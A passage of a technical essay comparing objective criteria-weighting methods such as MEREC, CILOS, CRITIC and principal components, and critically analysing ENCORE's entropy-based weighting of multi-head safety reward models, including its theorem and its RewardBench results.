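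This is nearly the reverse of CRITIC. The MEREC formula still divides by $n$ after a criterion is removed, so removing maths lowers the performance of every option that was above the worst on it, even though physics remains. An exact copy of a criterion would get the same weight as the original. MEREC mostly measures how far the options stand above the worst one, in ratio terms, and does not take into account whether the removal changes their order.

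That makes the weights very sensitive to the lowest score in each column. If someone recorded D's interview as 0.4 instead of 4, the weight of the interview would jump from 0.216 to 0.636. The standard deviation weight would barely change, from 0.320 to 0.318, since D already had the lowest interview score. The analyst must also replace any zeros with a positive number, and the choice of number is as arbitrary as the constant some analysts add before calculating share entropy.

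*Measuring performances through multiplicative functions by modifying the MEREC method* replaces the logarithmic measure with geometric or harmonic means to get results that vary less. The variants still weight each criterion by the effect of removing it, and they still do not test whether a score is accurate.

### CILOS, IDOCRIW and the cost of choosing the best

CILOS (criterion impact loss) takes the option that scores best on each criterion and measures how much of the best available score on every other criterion a decision-maker would lose by choosing it. According to Ayan and colleagues, Zavadskas and Podvezko developed the method from an idea of Mirkin's, and it works in the opposite direction to entropy weights, giving a criterion a larger weight when its relative loss is smaller.

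The analyst first turns costs into benefits by dividing the lowest cost by each cost. For each criterion $i$, let $a_{ij}$ be the score on criterion $j$ of the option that is best on $i$. The relative loss on $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{a_{jj} - a_{ij}}{a_{jj}},$$

and the weights $q_j$ are the solution, scaled to add up to 1, of

$$q_j \sum_i p_{ij} = \sum_k p_{jk}\, q_k \quad \text{for every criterion } j.$$

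The left side has the losses on criterion $j$ when the others are at their best, and the right side has the losses on the others when $j$ is at its best. Choosing D, who is best at maths and physics, loses half of the best interview score. Choosing B, who has the best interview, loses half of the best score in each subject. The equations then give all three criteria a weight of 1/3. Neither A nor C is best on any criterion, so their scores could change considerably without affecting the weights.

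With only two criteria, the weights are inversely proportional to the losses. If choosing the best option on one criterion lowers the other by 50%, and the reverse choice lowers the first by 1%, the first criterion gets 98% of the weight, even though it hardly distinguishes the two options. The method also cannot determine the weights when one option is best on every criterion, since every loss is zero and any weights satisfy the equations. This could easily happen with safety ratings, where many responses may have the top rating on every rule.

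IDOCRIW (integrated determination of objective criteria weights) multiplies the CILOS weights by the entropy weights and rescales the products to add up to 1, so that each method can offset the other's faults. For the applicants, the CILOS weights are equal, so IDOCRIW returns the entropy weights of 0.504, 0.343 and 0.154. In the case with losses of 1% and 50%, two options score 100 and 99 on a narrow criterion and 50 and 100 on a wide one. CILOS gives the narrow criterion 50 times the weight of the wide one, while entropy gives the wide one about 4,500 times the weight of the narrow one. The product still gives the wide one about 90 times the weight of the narrow one, so combining two extreme methods does not produce moderate weights here.

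### Principal components and shared variation

Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of criteria that varies most across the options. Wolny (2025), in *Comparison of Key Weighting Methods in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, notes that analysts use it mainly to build composite indicators, such as sustainability indices, and that people without statistical training find the results hard to interpret.

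The analyst rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and calculates the matrix of correlations, $R$. The first principal component is the vector $v$ that satisfies

$$Rv = \lambda v$$

for the largest possible $\lambda$, with the squares of its entries adding up to 1. One way to obtain weights is to use those squares. For the applicants, $v$ is (0.633, 0.647, −0.425), which accounts for 75% of the total variance and gives weights of 0.401, 0.419 and 0.180.

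In the example, weights taken from the first principal component favor redundant criteria. The two near-copies together get 82% of the weight, compared with 52% under CRITIC, and adding another science test would strengthen the component further. Wolny, however, lists resistance to redundancy among the advantages of principal components. Analysts who combine several components will get different weights, and must decide how many components to keep.

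The interview's negative entry is a further problem, because a good interview lowers the component's total. Squaring removes the minus sign and gives a usable weight, but the resulting sum is no longer that component.

When scores contain errors, weighting by shared variation tends to give very noisy criteria low weights, provided that all the criteria measure roughly the same quality and their errors are independent. The quality then affects every column, while each error affects only one. However, the same calculation would also give a low weight to a criterion that measures something unique, and a high weight to criteria that share an error, for example if one grader gave longer responses higher ratings on every rule.

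### What agreement between methods is worth

The table below gives the weights calculated from the applicants' data by eight methods. The last column gives the applicants' ranking when each set of weights is applied to the same max–min scores.

| Method | Maths | Physics | Interview | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.323 | 0.357 | 0.320 | D, C, B, A |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.414 | 0.347 | 0.238 | D, C, B, A |
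| LOPCOW | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.312 | D, C, B, A |
| CRITIC | 0.240 | 0.279 | 0.481 | C, B, D, A |
| MEREC | 0.479 | 0.304 | 0.216 | D, C, B, A |
| CILOS | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | D, C, B, A |
| IDOCRIW | 0.504 | 0.343 | 0.154 | D, C, B, A |
| Principal components | 0.401 | 0.419 | 0.180 | D, C, B, A |

Seven methods produce the same ranking (a rank correlation of 1), although the weight they give the interview varies from 0.154 to 0.333. CRITIC's ranking has a rank correlation of only 0.4 with theirs. The number of methods that favour D is a poor guide to the choice, because CRITIC is the only one in the table designed to discount the second science test. An employer who considers maths and physics two measures of one ability has good reason to prefer CRITIC's ranking.

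Mukhametzyanov found similar disagreements on larger matrices. For the second group of eight options, entropy, CRITIC and standard deviation weights all ranked the same option first, but each ranked a different one second. When he pooled the two groups, entropy weights gave a different top option from the other two methods.

Across the study's sets of options, a criterion's largest weight was up to 1.86 times its smallest under entropy, 1.41 times under CRITIC and 1.24 times under standard deviation. The entropy result is hard to reconcile with Wolny, who gives entropy, CRITIC and principal components the top mark of 5 for stability, a personal judgment based on the literature and experience. The steadiness of standard deviation weights is less impressive than it looks, because in a small matrix they can differ only slightly from equal weights.

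Researchers often cite a new method's agreement with established ones as support for it. Altıntaş does so after comparing the expanded version of CRITIC with six other methods on 12 criteria for 19 countries. *Similarity Analysis of Methods for Objective Determination of Weights* compares seven methods more systematically, with 100 tests for each matrix size and three to seven options. It uses two rank correlations, the ordinary correlation and the distance between results. All four measure how similar two methods are, so two methods with the same fault would score well on each.

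*A New Decision-Making Method Based on Shannon Entropy Analysis* reports that weights from the dispersion-based method have a correlation of 0.997 with entropy weights for the four jobs, and 0.979 for a second example with 21 financial ratios of four container shipping companies. In the second example, both methods give the most weight to the ratio of debt to equity, which is 0.59, 0.88, 6.08 and 988.50 for the four companies.

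The last figure is almost certainly a mistake. The same table lists debt as 90.81% of that company's assets, which implies a debt-to-equity ratio of about 9.9, or 988%. Someone seems to have entered a percentage in a column of plain ratios. Changing the figure to 9.885 lowers the criterion's entropy weight from 0.236 to about 0.09 and its dispersion-based weight from 0.128 to about 0.07. The two methods agreed so well partly because the error gave this criterion the highest weight in both.

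Similar rankings can also arise because the criteria are correlated, as with the European education systems. Suppose ten criteria have equal spread and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. One analyst weights them equally, while another gives one criterion a weight of 0.55 and the other nine 0.05 each. The two analysts' weighted totals have a correlation of 0.91. If the criteria were uncorrelated, the correlation between the totals would be 0.55.

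Testing whether weights are correct requires information from outside the matrix. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, reviews methods for a different task, approximating a person's weights when that person can only rank the criteria by importance. Researchers can test these methods on simulated problems with known "true" weights by counting how often the approximate weights select the option that is best under the true ones. By this measure, Barron and Barrett found in 1996 that averaging all the weights consistent with the ranking worked better than equal weights. Objective weights have no comparable "true" weights to be tested against, and Danielson treats them as a complement for when preference data are unavailable.

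### Measurement error

None of the eleven methods in pymcdm has a term for measurement error, and neither do the principal component weights above. SECA, another recent method, finds the weights and the options' totals together by optimisation, but Altıntaş describes it as also working from the scaled scores and their standard deviations.

The omission is hard to correct using a single matrix. If errors are independent of the true scores, a column's variance is the true variance plus the error variance, and one score per option is not enough to separate the two. An observed variance of 4 could be 3.9 true variance and 0.1 error variance, or the reverse, and the formulas would give the same weight. Factor analysis, a relative of principal components, gives each column a separate residual, but that residual combines error with any real quality that the other columns do not measure. Separating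 them would require repeated ratings of the same options or a trusted outside standard.

| Method | What raises a weight | Main weakness | Effect of random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Wide spread | Depends on scaling; max–min inflates trivial differences | Indistinguishable from real spread |
| Coefficient of variation | Wide spread relative to the mean | Changes when scores are shifted or reversed | Usually raises the weight |
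| LOPCOW | High scaled scores relative to their spread | Favours columns bunched near the best score | Indistinguishable from real spread |
| CRITIC | Wide spread, low or negative correlation | Barely corrects for duplicates in long lists | Raises the weight by weakening correlations |
| MEREC | Large ratios to the worst score | Depends on the lowest score; ignores redundancy | One false low score can dominate |
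| CILOS | Small losses when other criteria are at their best | Ignores options that are best at nothing | Enters through the scores of the best options |
| IDOCRIW | High product of entropy and CILOS weights | Can remain as extreme as entropy | Enters through both sets of weights |
| Principal components | Variation shared with other criteria | Rewards redundancy; signs may be negative | Lowers the weight if independent, raises it if shared |

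## Calculating ENCORE weights, and what its experiments found

Unlike the methods from operations research, ENCORE is designed to account for unreliable scores, and it treats high rating entropy as a sign that scores are unreliable. The preprint *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* introduced the method in March 2025, and the final version appeared at the AAAI conference in January 2026.

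### From ratings to weights

With help from GPT-4, Li and colleagues chose the ten safety rules they considered most critical and representative from a pool of 100. They combined two sets of preference pairs, HH-RLHF from Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University, into about 70,000 pairs. Llama3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, then rated every response on each of the ten rules, producing about 1.4 million ratings.

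The ratings have two uses. They train the ten heads of a multi-head reward model, and they also supply the weights. If $p_k(s)$ is the share of responses that received the rating $s$ on rule $k$, the rating entropy of the rule is

$$H_k = -\sum_s p_k(s)\ln p_k(s),$$

and its weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$, which is 2 by default, controls how strongly the formula penalises entropy. A very high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, and one close to zero gives nearly all the weight to the rule with the lowest entropy. The calculation pools chosen and rejected responses and does not use the annotators' choices.

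Five invented rules show what the formula does at the default temperature.

| Ratings on the rule | $H_k$ | $e^{-H_k/2}$ | Weight | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.280 | 0 |
| 1 for 90% of responses, 0 for 10% | 0.325 | 0.850 | 0.238 | 0.072 |
| 0.8 for half, 0.9 for half | 0.693 | 0.707 | 0.198 | 0.010 |
| 0 for half, 1 for half | 0.693 | 0.707 | 0.198 | 0.099 |
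| Evenly spread over 0, 0.1, …, 1 | 2.398 | 0.302 | 0.085 | 0.027 |

The constant rule gets about 3.3 times the weight of the rule whose ratings are spread evenly over eleven scores. The ratio is the square root of 11, because at a temperature of 2 the weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of equally common ratings. With ten rules and eleven possible scores, no weight can rise above 0.27 or fall below 0.03. Share entropy can produce much larger differences, and it gives one of the education indicators about 59 times the weight of another.

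The penalty is much harsher at lower temperatures. The ratio of the constant rule's weight to the evenly spread rule's is 11 at a temperature of 1 and 121 at 0.5. The ratio also depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper gives only as "log". With entropy in bits, the ratio at the default temperature is 5.6, so entropies calculated in bits need to be multiplied by 0.693 before they are used in the weights.

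The last column of the table is a rough measure of each rule's influence. The evenly spread rule has less than half the weight of the rule that alternates between 0.8 and 0.9, yet it contributes 2.7 times as much variation to the total. When ratings are spread evenly over neighbouring scores, doubling the number of scores roughly doubles the standard deviation but divides the weight by only 1.4. At the default temperature, ENCORE therefore reduces the advantage of widely spread rules without reversing it.

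In use, the weights multiply the heads' predictions and not the original ratings. This matters for noise. A head trained to minimise squared error learns the average rating for each kind of response, so with enough data most of the random error in the ratings never reaches its output. ENCORE still calculates entropy from the ratings, error included, and so penalises noise that training has already partly removed. (The printed formula for the training loss subtracts ten separate ratings from a single weighted sum, which cannot be right. The text describes ordinary regression on each rule.)

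It is odd that a constant rule gets the largest weight, since it cannot affect any ranking. This is harmless when picking the best of several responses, but reinforcement learning usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the table, the constant rule takes up 28% of the weight, which shrinks every difference in reward by 28%. This has the same effect as raising the penalty.

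### Entropy and accuracy across ten rules

The case for penalising entropy is that rules with higher rating entropy tended to be less accurate. Li and colleagues calculated both quantities for each of the ten rules, measuring accuracy as how often a rule's ratings favoured the response that annotators chose. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the combined data, though the paper also gives −0.87 for HH-RLHF elsewhere. The correlations were weaker with differential entropy, a version for continuous scores. The pattern also appeared when the smaller Llama3-8B-Instruct rated a larger set of 170,000 HH-RLHF samples.

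Each correlation is based on only ten points, one for each rule. Having 70,000 pairs makes the estimate of each rule's accuracy precise, but it does not add points. For ten independent points, a correlation of −0.84 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.96 to −0.45, and one of −0.96 has an interval from −0.99 to −0.84. The true uncertainty is larger, because the same model rated all ten rules and several of them overlap. The third correlation does not independently confirm the first two, because the combined data include both of the other datasets.

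The negative relation among these ten rules is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. It may not hold for other rules, though, and the remaining 90 in the pool would have been an obvious place to check.

Li and colleagues suggest that a high-entropy rule produces ratings close to a uniform distribution and so behaves like random guessing. But evenly spread ratings need not be random. Exam marks can be spread evenly from 0 to 100 and still reflect what students know. An unclear rule could also lead a model both to spread its ratings and to make more mistakes, in which case the mistakes would come from the unclear rule rather than the high entropy. Li and colleagues also suggest that human annotators are "low-entropy raters", more decisive than language models. The data cannot support this, because the annotators only chose between two responses and gave no ratings from which to calculate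 entropy.

Swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in every pair would not change the ten entropies or the ten weights, but a rule that agreed with annotators on 80% of pairs, with no ties, would then agree on 20%. Any link between entropy and accuracy therefore depends on the particular rules, raters and datasets, and a developer who has preference pairs can check it directly.

### How ties affect a rule's accuracy

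Ties complicate that check because two responses to one prompt often get the same rating on a rule, especially when the rule has low entropy. If the two ratings were independent, they would tie 9% of the time on the evenly spread rule in the table above and 82% of the time on the rule that 90% of responses satisfy.

One rule might be tied on 60% of pairs and right on 80% of the rest, while another is tied on 10% and right on 70% of the rest.

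| Treatment of ties | Rule with 60% ties | Rule with 10% ties |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 32% | 63% |
| Count each as half right | 62% | 68% |
| Leave them out | 80% | 70% |

The rule with many ties is much worse than the other, slightly worse, or clearly better, depending on how ties are treated, which papers rarely mention. If ties are common on low-entropy rules, this choice could change the size or even the sign of a correlation between entropy and accuracy.

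Li and colleagues count a reward model as correct on a pair only if the chosen response gets a strictly higher reward, so a tie is an error. This matters much more for the ratings of single rules than for the finished model, whose heads produce finely graded numbers that almost never tie. Li and colleagues do not state in the main text whether the accuracies in the correlation follow the same definition. If they do, low-entropy rules were more accurate despite being penalized for ties, and the finding is stronger than it looks. If ties were left out, each low-entropy rule was judged only on pairs whose two responses received different ratings, which may be the easier ones. A replication should report each rule's share of ties beside its accuracy.

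### A theorem about a different property

Li and colleagues also present a theorem about fitting the weights to preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry model. According to the theorem, if a developer starts with every weight at or near zero and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss, the weight of a "maximally entropic" rule will stay small.

How far a weight moves depends on the slope of the loss. Let $\Delta_k$ be the rating of the chosen response on rule $k$ minus the rating of the rejected one. When all weights are zero, the slope of the average loss is

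$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = -\frac{1}{2}\,\overline{\Delta_k},$$

where the bar means the average over all pairs. The weight stays put at this point only if chosen and rejected responses have the same average rating. Entropy does not enter the formula. The theorem brings it in through its wording, which explains "maximally entropic" as meaning that the rule "does not rate correct responses higher than incorrect ones". That property does make the slope vanish, but it is not the same as having evenly spread ratings.

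A rule can have high entropy and still predict preferences perfectly. Suppose the ratings of chosen responses are spread evenly over 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and those of rejected responses over 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The entropy is then as high as ten scores allow, yet the chosen response has the higher rating in every pair, by 0.5 on average. Fitting this rule by itself would raise its weight without limit, while ENCORE gives it about a third of the weight of a rule that rates every response the same.

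The constant rule fits the theorem's conclusion. Its lead is zero in every pair, so the slope is always zero and its weight stays at its starting value. Fitting would therefore ignore this rule, although ENCORE gives it the most weight.

In a remark after the theorem, Li and colleagues extend the argument to partly noisy rules. They write that a large noisy component brings the expected lead close to zero and weakens the slope, which makes entropy a "smooth proxy for informativeness, not a binary filter". Noise has this effect when random ratings replace real ones. If half of the pairs got random ratings, for example, the average lead would halve. But if random error that averages out to zero is added to real ratings, the average lead and the slope at the start stay the same.

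Noise does lower a fitted weight later in training. Suppose one rule always gives the chosen response 0.6 and the rejected one 0.4. A second rule gives the chosen response 1 and the rejected one 0 in 60% of pairs, and the reverse in the other 40%. Both rules have an average lead of 0.2, so their weights start to rise at the same rate. If the developer fits each rule separately, the weight of the first, which is always right, keeps growing, while the weight of the second stops at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

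ENCORE gives these two rules the same weight because both have an entropy of ln 2, with half of their ratings at one score and half at another. The less accurate rule separates responses by 1 and the accurate one by 0.2, so the less accurate rule would have five times the effect on the total.

### The gain on RewardBench

The main experiment used RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI that tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Li and colleagues trained a model based on Llama3.1-8B and tested it on the five safety subsets. It scored 88.5% with ENCORE weights, 85.5% with equal weights, and 86.0% with a gating network, a small neural network trained to choose the weights for each input.

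The subsets contain 136, 100, 100, 154 and 250 pairs. With these sizes, the printed percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs, and the calculated totals for all the multi-head models match the printed totals to within 0.1 points.

| Subset | Pairs | Equal weights | Gating network | ENCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | 136 | 108 | 105 | 125 |
| Refusals Dangerous | 100 | 98 | 97 | 98 |
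| Refusals Offensive | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | 151 | 151 | 151 |
| XSTest Should Respond | 250 | 176 | 184 | 181 |
| Total | 740 | 633 | 637 | 655 |

ENCORE's lead over equal weights is 22 pairs out of 740, with 17 in Do Not Answer and five in XSTest Should Respond, which has harmless requests that sound dangerous. On the remaining three subsets, equal weights missed only five of 354 pairs, and ENCORE also missed five. The gating network beat ENCORE by three pairs on XSTest Should Respond but lost by 20 on Do Not Answer.

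Most of the result therefore depends on a single group of 136 questions. A gain of 17 there is large enough to take seriously, but it may be due more to which of the ten rules suit those questions than to entropy. Random weights would be a good test of this. They averaged 84.2%, but over only three draws, and the paper does not report how much the draws varied. If one in ten random sets of weights reached 88%, ENCORE's score would be unremarkable.

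Using separate heads raised the score about as much as weighting them with ENCORE. A reward model with one output, trained on the same pairs from the same initial parameters, scored 82.7%. Ten equally weighted heads scored 2.8 points higher, and ENCORE's weights added another 3.0. A single-output model that did not start from an existing reward model scored 66.6%. It preferred the right response for only 34 of the 250 harmless requests, evidently because it had learned to favour refusals.

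Li and colleagues also tried averaging only the five rules with the lowest entropy. This beat a random selection of rules but did worse than weighting all ten. They mention, as future work, that entropy could serve as a penalty in their earlier method, which selects the rules on which two responses differ most. This would make sense because a rule can give two responses very different scores regardless of its entropy over the whole dataset.

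A second test started from FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama3-8B. ENCORE scored 83.1%, random weights averaged 80.6% and equal weights scored 77.7%. Because equal weights did worse than random ones, ENCORE's lead over them is weaker evidence for its method.

Two of these totals also don't match their subset scores. ENCORE's subset scores (90.4%, 99%, 100%, 98.7% and 68.8%) work out to 646 correct pairs, or 87.3%, but the printed total is 83.1%. The subset scores for equal weights work out to 76.8%, but the printed total is 77.7%. The totals in the table's other rows match their subset scores. ENCORE beats equal weights either way, by 5.4 points using the printed totals and by 10.5 using the subset scores.

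If the subset scores are right, the gain also comes mostly from different questions this time. Of the 78 additional pairs that ENCORE ranks correctly, 67 involve harmless requests and only eight are in Do Not Answer. A method that reliably gave more weight to the more accurate rules might still help different models on different questions, but two models are too few to distinguish that from luck.

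ENCORE also takes its weights from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but is then tested on RewardBench, and a head's accuracy on one dataset can be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The LessWrong post *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* examined ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 labelled heads. Only one head predicted human judgments better than chance on HH-RLHF, but 17 or 18 did on RewardBench and HelpSteer2, another structured dataset.

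The scores are now mainly of historical interest. ENCORE beat GPT-4o (80.8%) and Claude 3.5 (81.6%) as judges, but both models are several generations old. RewardBench 2 succeeded RewardBench in 2025, and researchers have moved to harder and more varied tests. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared weighting methods on six sets of preference pairs: RubricBench, ResearchQA, JudgeBench, the chat part of RM-Bench, the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, and the difficult chat questions from the original RewardBench. None of the six is a safety test, so a developer checking whether ENCORE still helps would have to add one.

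### Entropy and spread in later reward methods

Much of the 2026 work on weighting has moved from fixed lists of rules to a few criteria that a language model or an expert writes for each prompt. The model in training produces a group of 8 or 16 responses, and the training method reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. ENCORE is hard to apply in this setting because it needs many ratings on the same rule to estimate how often each rating occurs.

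Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, tested the entropy formula from operations research there, rather than ENCORE's. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, on 2,560 prompts with three to five criteria each. For every prompt, the model wrote eight responses, and a judge model compared each pair of responses on each criterion. A response's score on a criterion was the share of its seven comparisons it won, with a tie counting as half a win. They then applied max–min scaling to the scores and calculated share entropy weights.

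Shen and colleagues mixed these entropy weights with preset ones that a language model had assigned when writing the criteria. The trained model averaged 61.46 on four writing and chat benchmarks, compared with 60.24 for the preset weights alone. Principal component weights reached 62.16 and CRITIC weights 63.02. Shen and colleagues say entropy weights scored lower than these two because entropy ignores correlations between criteria and is sensitive to judge errors and extreme responses, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

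One example is a request for a love poem, judged on four criteria. Applying the formulas to the published win rates shows how much the methods differ on the same eight poems.

| Weights | Is a poem | Makes the requested contrast | Poetic craft | Sincere tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| CRITIC | 0.241 | 0.295 | 0.264 | 0.200 |
| Share entropy | 0.416 | 0.144 | 0.221 | 0.219 |
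| ENCORE formula | 0.251 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.264 |

Share entropy gives the most weight to the criterion of being a poem, because three of the eight responses tie for last place on it. ENCORE's formula gives the criteria nearly equal weights, because with only eight responses, most win rates occur once or twice and the entropies can't differ much.

The benchmark gains are modest evidence for any of these formulas. Each average is a single figure with no measure of variation between training runs, and the judge that supplied the training rewards also graded the benchmarks. The mixing rule matters about as much as the formula. Multiplying the CRITIC weights by the preset ones gave an average of 59.98, worse than using the preset weights alone. In the poem example, the rule that performed best put only 16% of the mixture on the CRITIC weights.

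Other methods reward spread without entropy. POW3R, from May 2026, raises the weight of criteria on which the current responses differ. *RuACT* (2026) uses a simplified version as a baseline, multiplying the weight of each pass-or-fail criterion by

$$1 + 2p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that pass. A criterion that half of the responses pass has its weight multiplied by 1.5, and one that all of them pass keeps its original weight. ENCORE's formula would do the reverse and multiply the weight of the evenly split criterion by 0.71 relative to the constant one.

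The results for POW3R are mixed. *RAR^2* found that it raised the average score on medical and professional questions from 30.62 to 32.10 for a small model and from 43.85 to 45.61 for a larger one, compared with using all criteria at their original weights. Shen and colleagues found that it scored 52.98, below the 54.77 they got when the judge gave each response one overall score. The two comparisons used different baselines and tasks, so they do not contradict each other, but they do not show that giving more weight to criteria with more spread helps in general.

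*RAR^2* raised the averages a further 1.6 and 1.9 points above POW3R's by adding a check on reliability. Its judge rates the same response several times, and the method drops criteria whose scores probably differ between responses only because the judge is inconsistent. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) counts a criterion toward the reward only if its reliability is at least 0.8 and the standard deviation of its scores is more than 5% of the possible range. A constant rule, which gets the largest weight in ENCORE, would be excluded.

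In agent safety, the choice of weights has made less difference. Loye and colleagues compared their fixed weights for four dimensions of behaviour with weights that a judge model generated for each task. Across three models, the fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness scores differed by at most one point in either direction. They kept the fixed weights because these were simpler and easier to reproduce.

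## Deciding whether spread is information or noise

The entropy weight method treats wide spread as information, while ENCORE treats high rating entropy as a sign of noise. Either can be right, because a careful rater and a careless one can produce the same set of ratings. The example below applies four rules to ten responses. The responses are listed in order of true quality, which the analyst does not know.

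| Rule | Ratings, from the worst response to the best | Entropy weight | ENCORE weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 for every response | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.4, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| D | 1 for nine responses, 0 for one | 0.26 | 0.34 |

Only ENCORE gives A any weight. This doesn't affect the ranking of these ten responses, because A adds the same amount to every total, but it matters when a developer applies the weights to new responses. A new response that scored 0 on A would lose 0.36 under the ENCORE weights and nothing under the entropy weights.

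*Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* defends the large weight in an appendix, arguing that a capable language model would rarely give constant ratings and that such ratings may reflect a "genuinely confident judgment" that every response satisfies the rule. That is possible, but a rater who gave every response 0.9 without reading any of them would produce the same ratings.

Both methods give B and C the same weight, because their formulas depend only on which ratings occur and how often, not on which response received each rating. B puts the responses in perfect order of quality, while C has the same ten ratings shuffled and a correlation of 0.006 with quality. A total that counts B and C equally has a correlation of 0.71 with quality, compared with 1 for B alone.

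D raises a similar problem. If its single 0 belongs to the response that is best on B, the ENCORE weights rank that response last and the entropy weights rank it fourth. Last place is right for a serious violation and badly wrong for a slip by the rater. (Coding the violation as 1 and the other responses as 0 would raise D's entropy weight to 0.88 and leave its ENCORE weight unchanged.)

### The best weights for known signal and noise

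Suppose that every rule measures the same underlying quality $q$, scaled to have a variance of 1. A response's rating on rule $k$ is

$$x_k = a_k q + e_k,$$

where $a_k$ is the strength of the signal and $e_k$ is random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $s_k$. The noise is independent of quality and of the noise on the other rules. The observed variance of the ratings is then $a_k^2 + s_k^2$.

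Adding up the weighted ratings gives a total whose ratio of signal variance to noise variance is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_k w_k a_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2 s_k^2}.$$

The best weights make this ratio as large as possible. To find them, let $u_k = w_k s_k$ and $v_k = a_k / s_k$. The ratio becomes $(\sum u_k v_k)^2 / \sum u_k^2$, which by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality cannot exceed $\sum v_k^2$. It reaches that limit when $u_k$ is proportional to $v_k$, which means

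$$w_k \propto \frac{a_k}{s_k^2}.$$

Doubling a rule's signal doubles the weight it deserves, and doubling its noise divides that weight by four.

Now take two rules, the first with $a = 1$ and $s = 1$. If the second has twice the signal ($a = 2$, $s = 1$), its weight should be 0.67. If it has twice the noise instead ($a = 1$, $s = 2$), its weight should be 0.20. The observed variances are 2 and 5 in both cases, so any method that uses only each rule's spread must give the same weights in both.

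The next table shows the downside of this when column means are equal for the entropy weight method, and when ratings are bell-shaped on a fine scale for ENCORE.

| Method | Weight of the wider rule | Correlation of total with quality, if the extra spread is signal | The same, if it is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights | 0.67 or 0.20 | 0.913 | 0.745 |
| Entropy weight method | 0.71 | 0.912 | 0.566 |
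| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.905 | 0.667 |
| ENCORE | 0.44 | 0.897 | 0.691 |

Here, mistaking noise for signal does much more harm than mistaking signal for noise. Entropy weights lose about a quarter of the attainable correlation when the extra spread is noise. If the extra spread is signal, the second rule is so informative that even ENCORE's low weight for it does little harm.

This advantage for ENCORE depends on both rules having some signal. Suppose instead that nine rules are pure noise with a variance of 1, and a tenth has $a = 2$ and $s = 1$. The total then correlates with quality at 0.86 under entropy weights, 0.53 under equal weights and 0.40 under ENCORE. A developer who is unsure whether most of the rules are relevant has less reason to penalise those with widely spread scores.

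Multiplying each best weight by the rule's standard deviation gives a clearer answer, because a rule's influence depends on both. Let $R_k$ be the share of a rule's observed variance that is signal, $a_k^2/(a_k^2 + s_k^2)$. The product is

$$w_k\sqrt{a_k^2 + s_k^2} \;\propto\; \frac{\sqrt{R_k}}{1 - R_k}.$$

Spread cancels out in this model, so a wider rule should have more influence than a narrower one only if a larger share of its variance is signal. In the two-rule example, that share is 0.5 for the narrow rule and either 0.8 or 0.2 for the wide one.

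Giving the wide rule a larger weight is harder to justify, since it already has more influence at equal weights. With an observed variance of 5, it should get the larger weight only if signal makes up more than 64% of that variance.

### Pass-or-fail ratings

The same principle applies to pass/fail criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) borrows a model from the statistics of exams. Each criterion has a difficulty, the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing, and a discrimination, how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality.

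At a given level of quality, the best weight for a criterion is the slope of its pass probability $P$, divided by $P(1-P)$. The slope is the signal, and $P(1-P)$ is the variance of a single pass-or-fail verdict, so the weight is again signal divided by noise variance.

The result depends on the curve that links quality to passing. With a logistic curve, the slope is the discrimination times $P(1-P)$. The $P(1-P)$ factor cancels the variance, so the best weight is the discrimination alone. Spread then doesn't affect the weight, contrary to both conventions. A criterion that responses pass half the time and one that they pass 98% of the time should get equal weight if they have the same discrimination.

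Yazdani and colleagues use the normal curve instead. Under that curve, if the two criteria discriminate equally well, the one with a 98% pass rate should get about 1.5 times the weight of the one with a 50% pass rate. They prove that with this curve no fixed set of weights is best at every level of quality unless the criteria have identical parameters, so their method estimates each response's quality from its whole pattern of passes and failures.

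Differences in discrimination added little to the model's predictions. Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. Across four datasets, the model gave a pass a higher predicted probability than a failure 79.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when every criterion had the same discrimination. On one dataset, RubricBench, equal discrimination did slightly better. A neural network estimated the discriminations from the text of the criteria, so they may be inaccurate, but the comparison gives no reason to expect much from unequal weights on those rubrics.

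### Spread and mutual information

Information theory has a measure that separates the two explanations of spread. The mutual information between a rule's rating $X$ and the true quality $Q$ is

$$I(X;Q) = H(X) - H(X|Q).$$

$H(X)$ is the entropy of the ratings. $H(X|Q)$ is the entropy that remains when the true quality $Q$ is known, so it measures noise. The difference, $H(X) - H(X|Q)$, is the number of bits of information a rating gives about quality.

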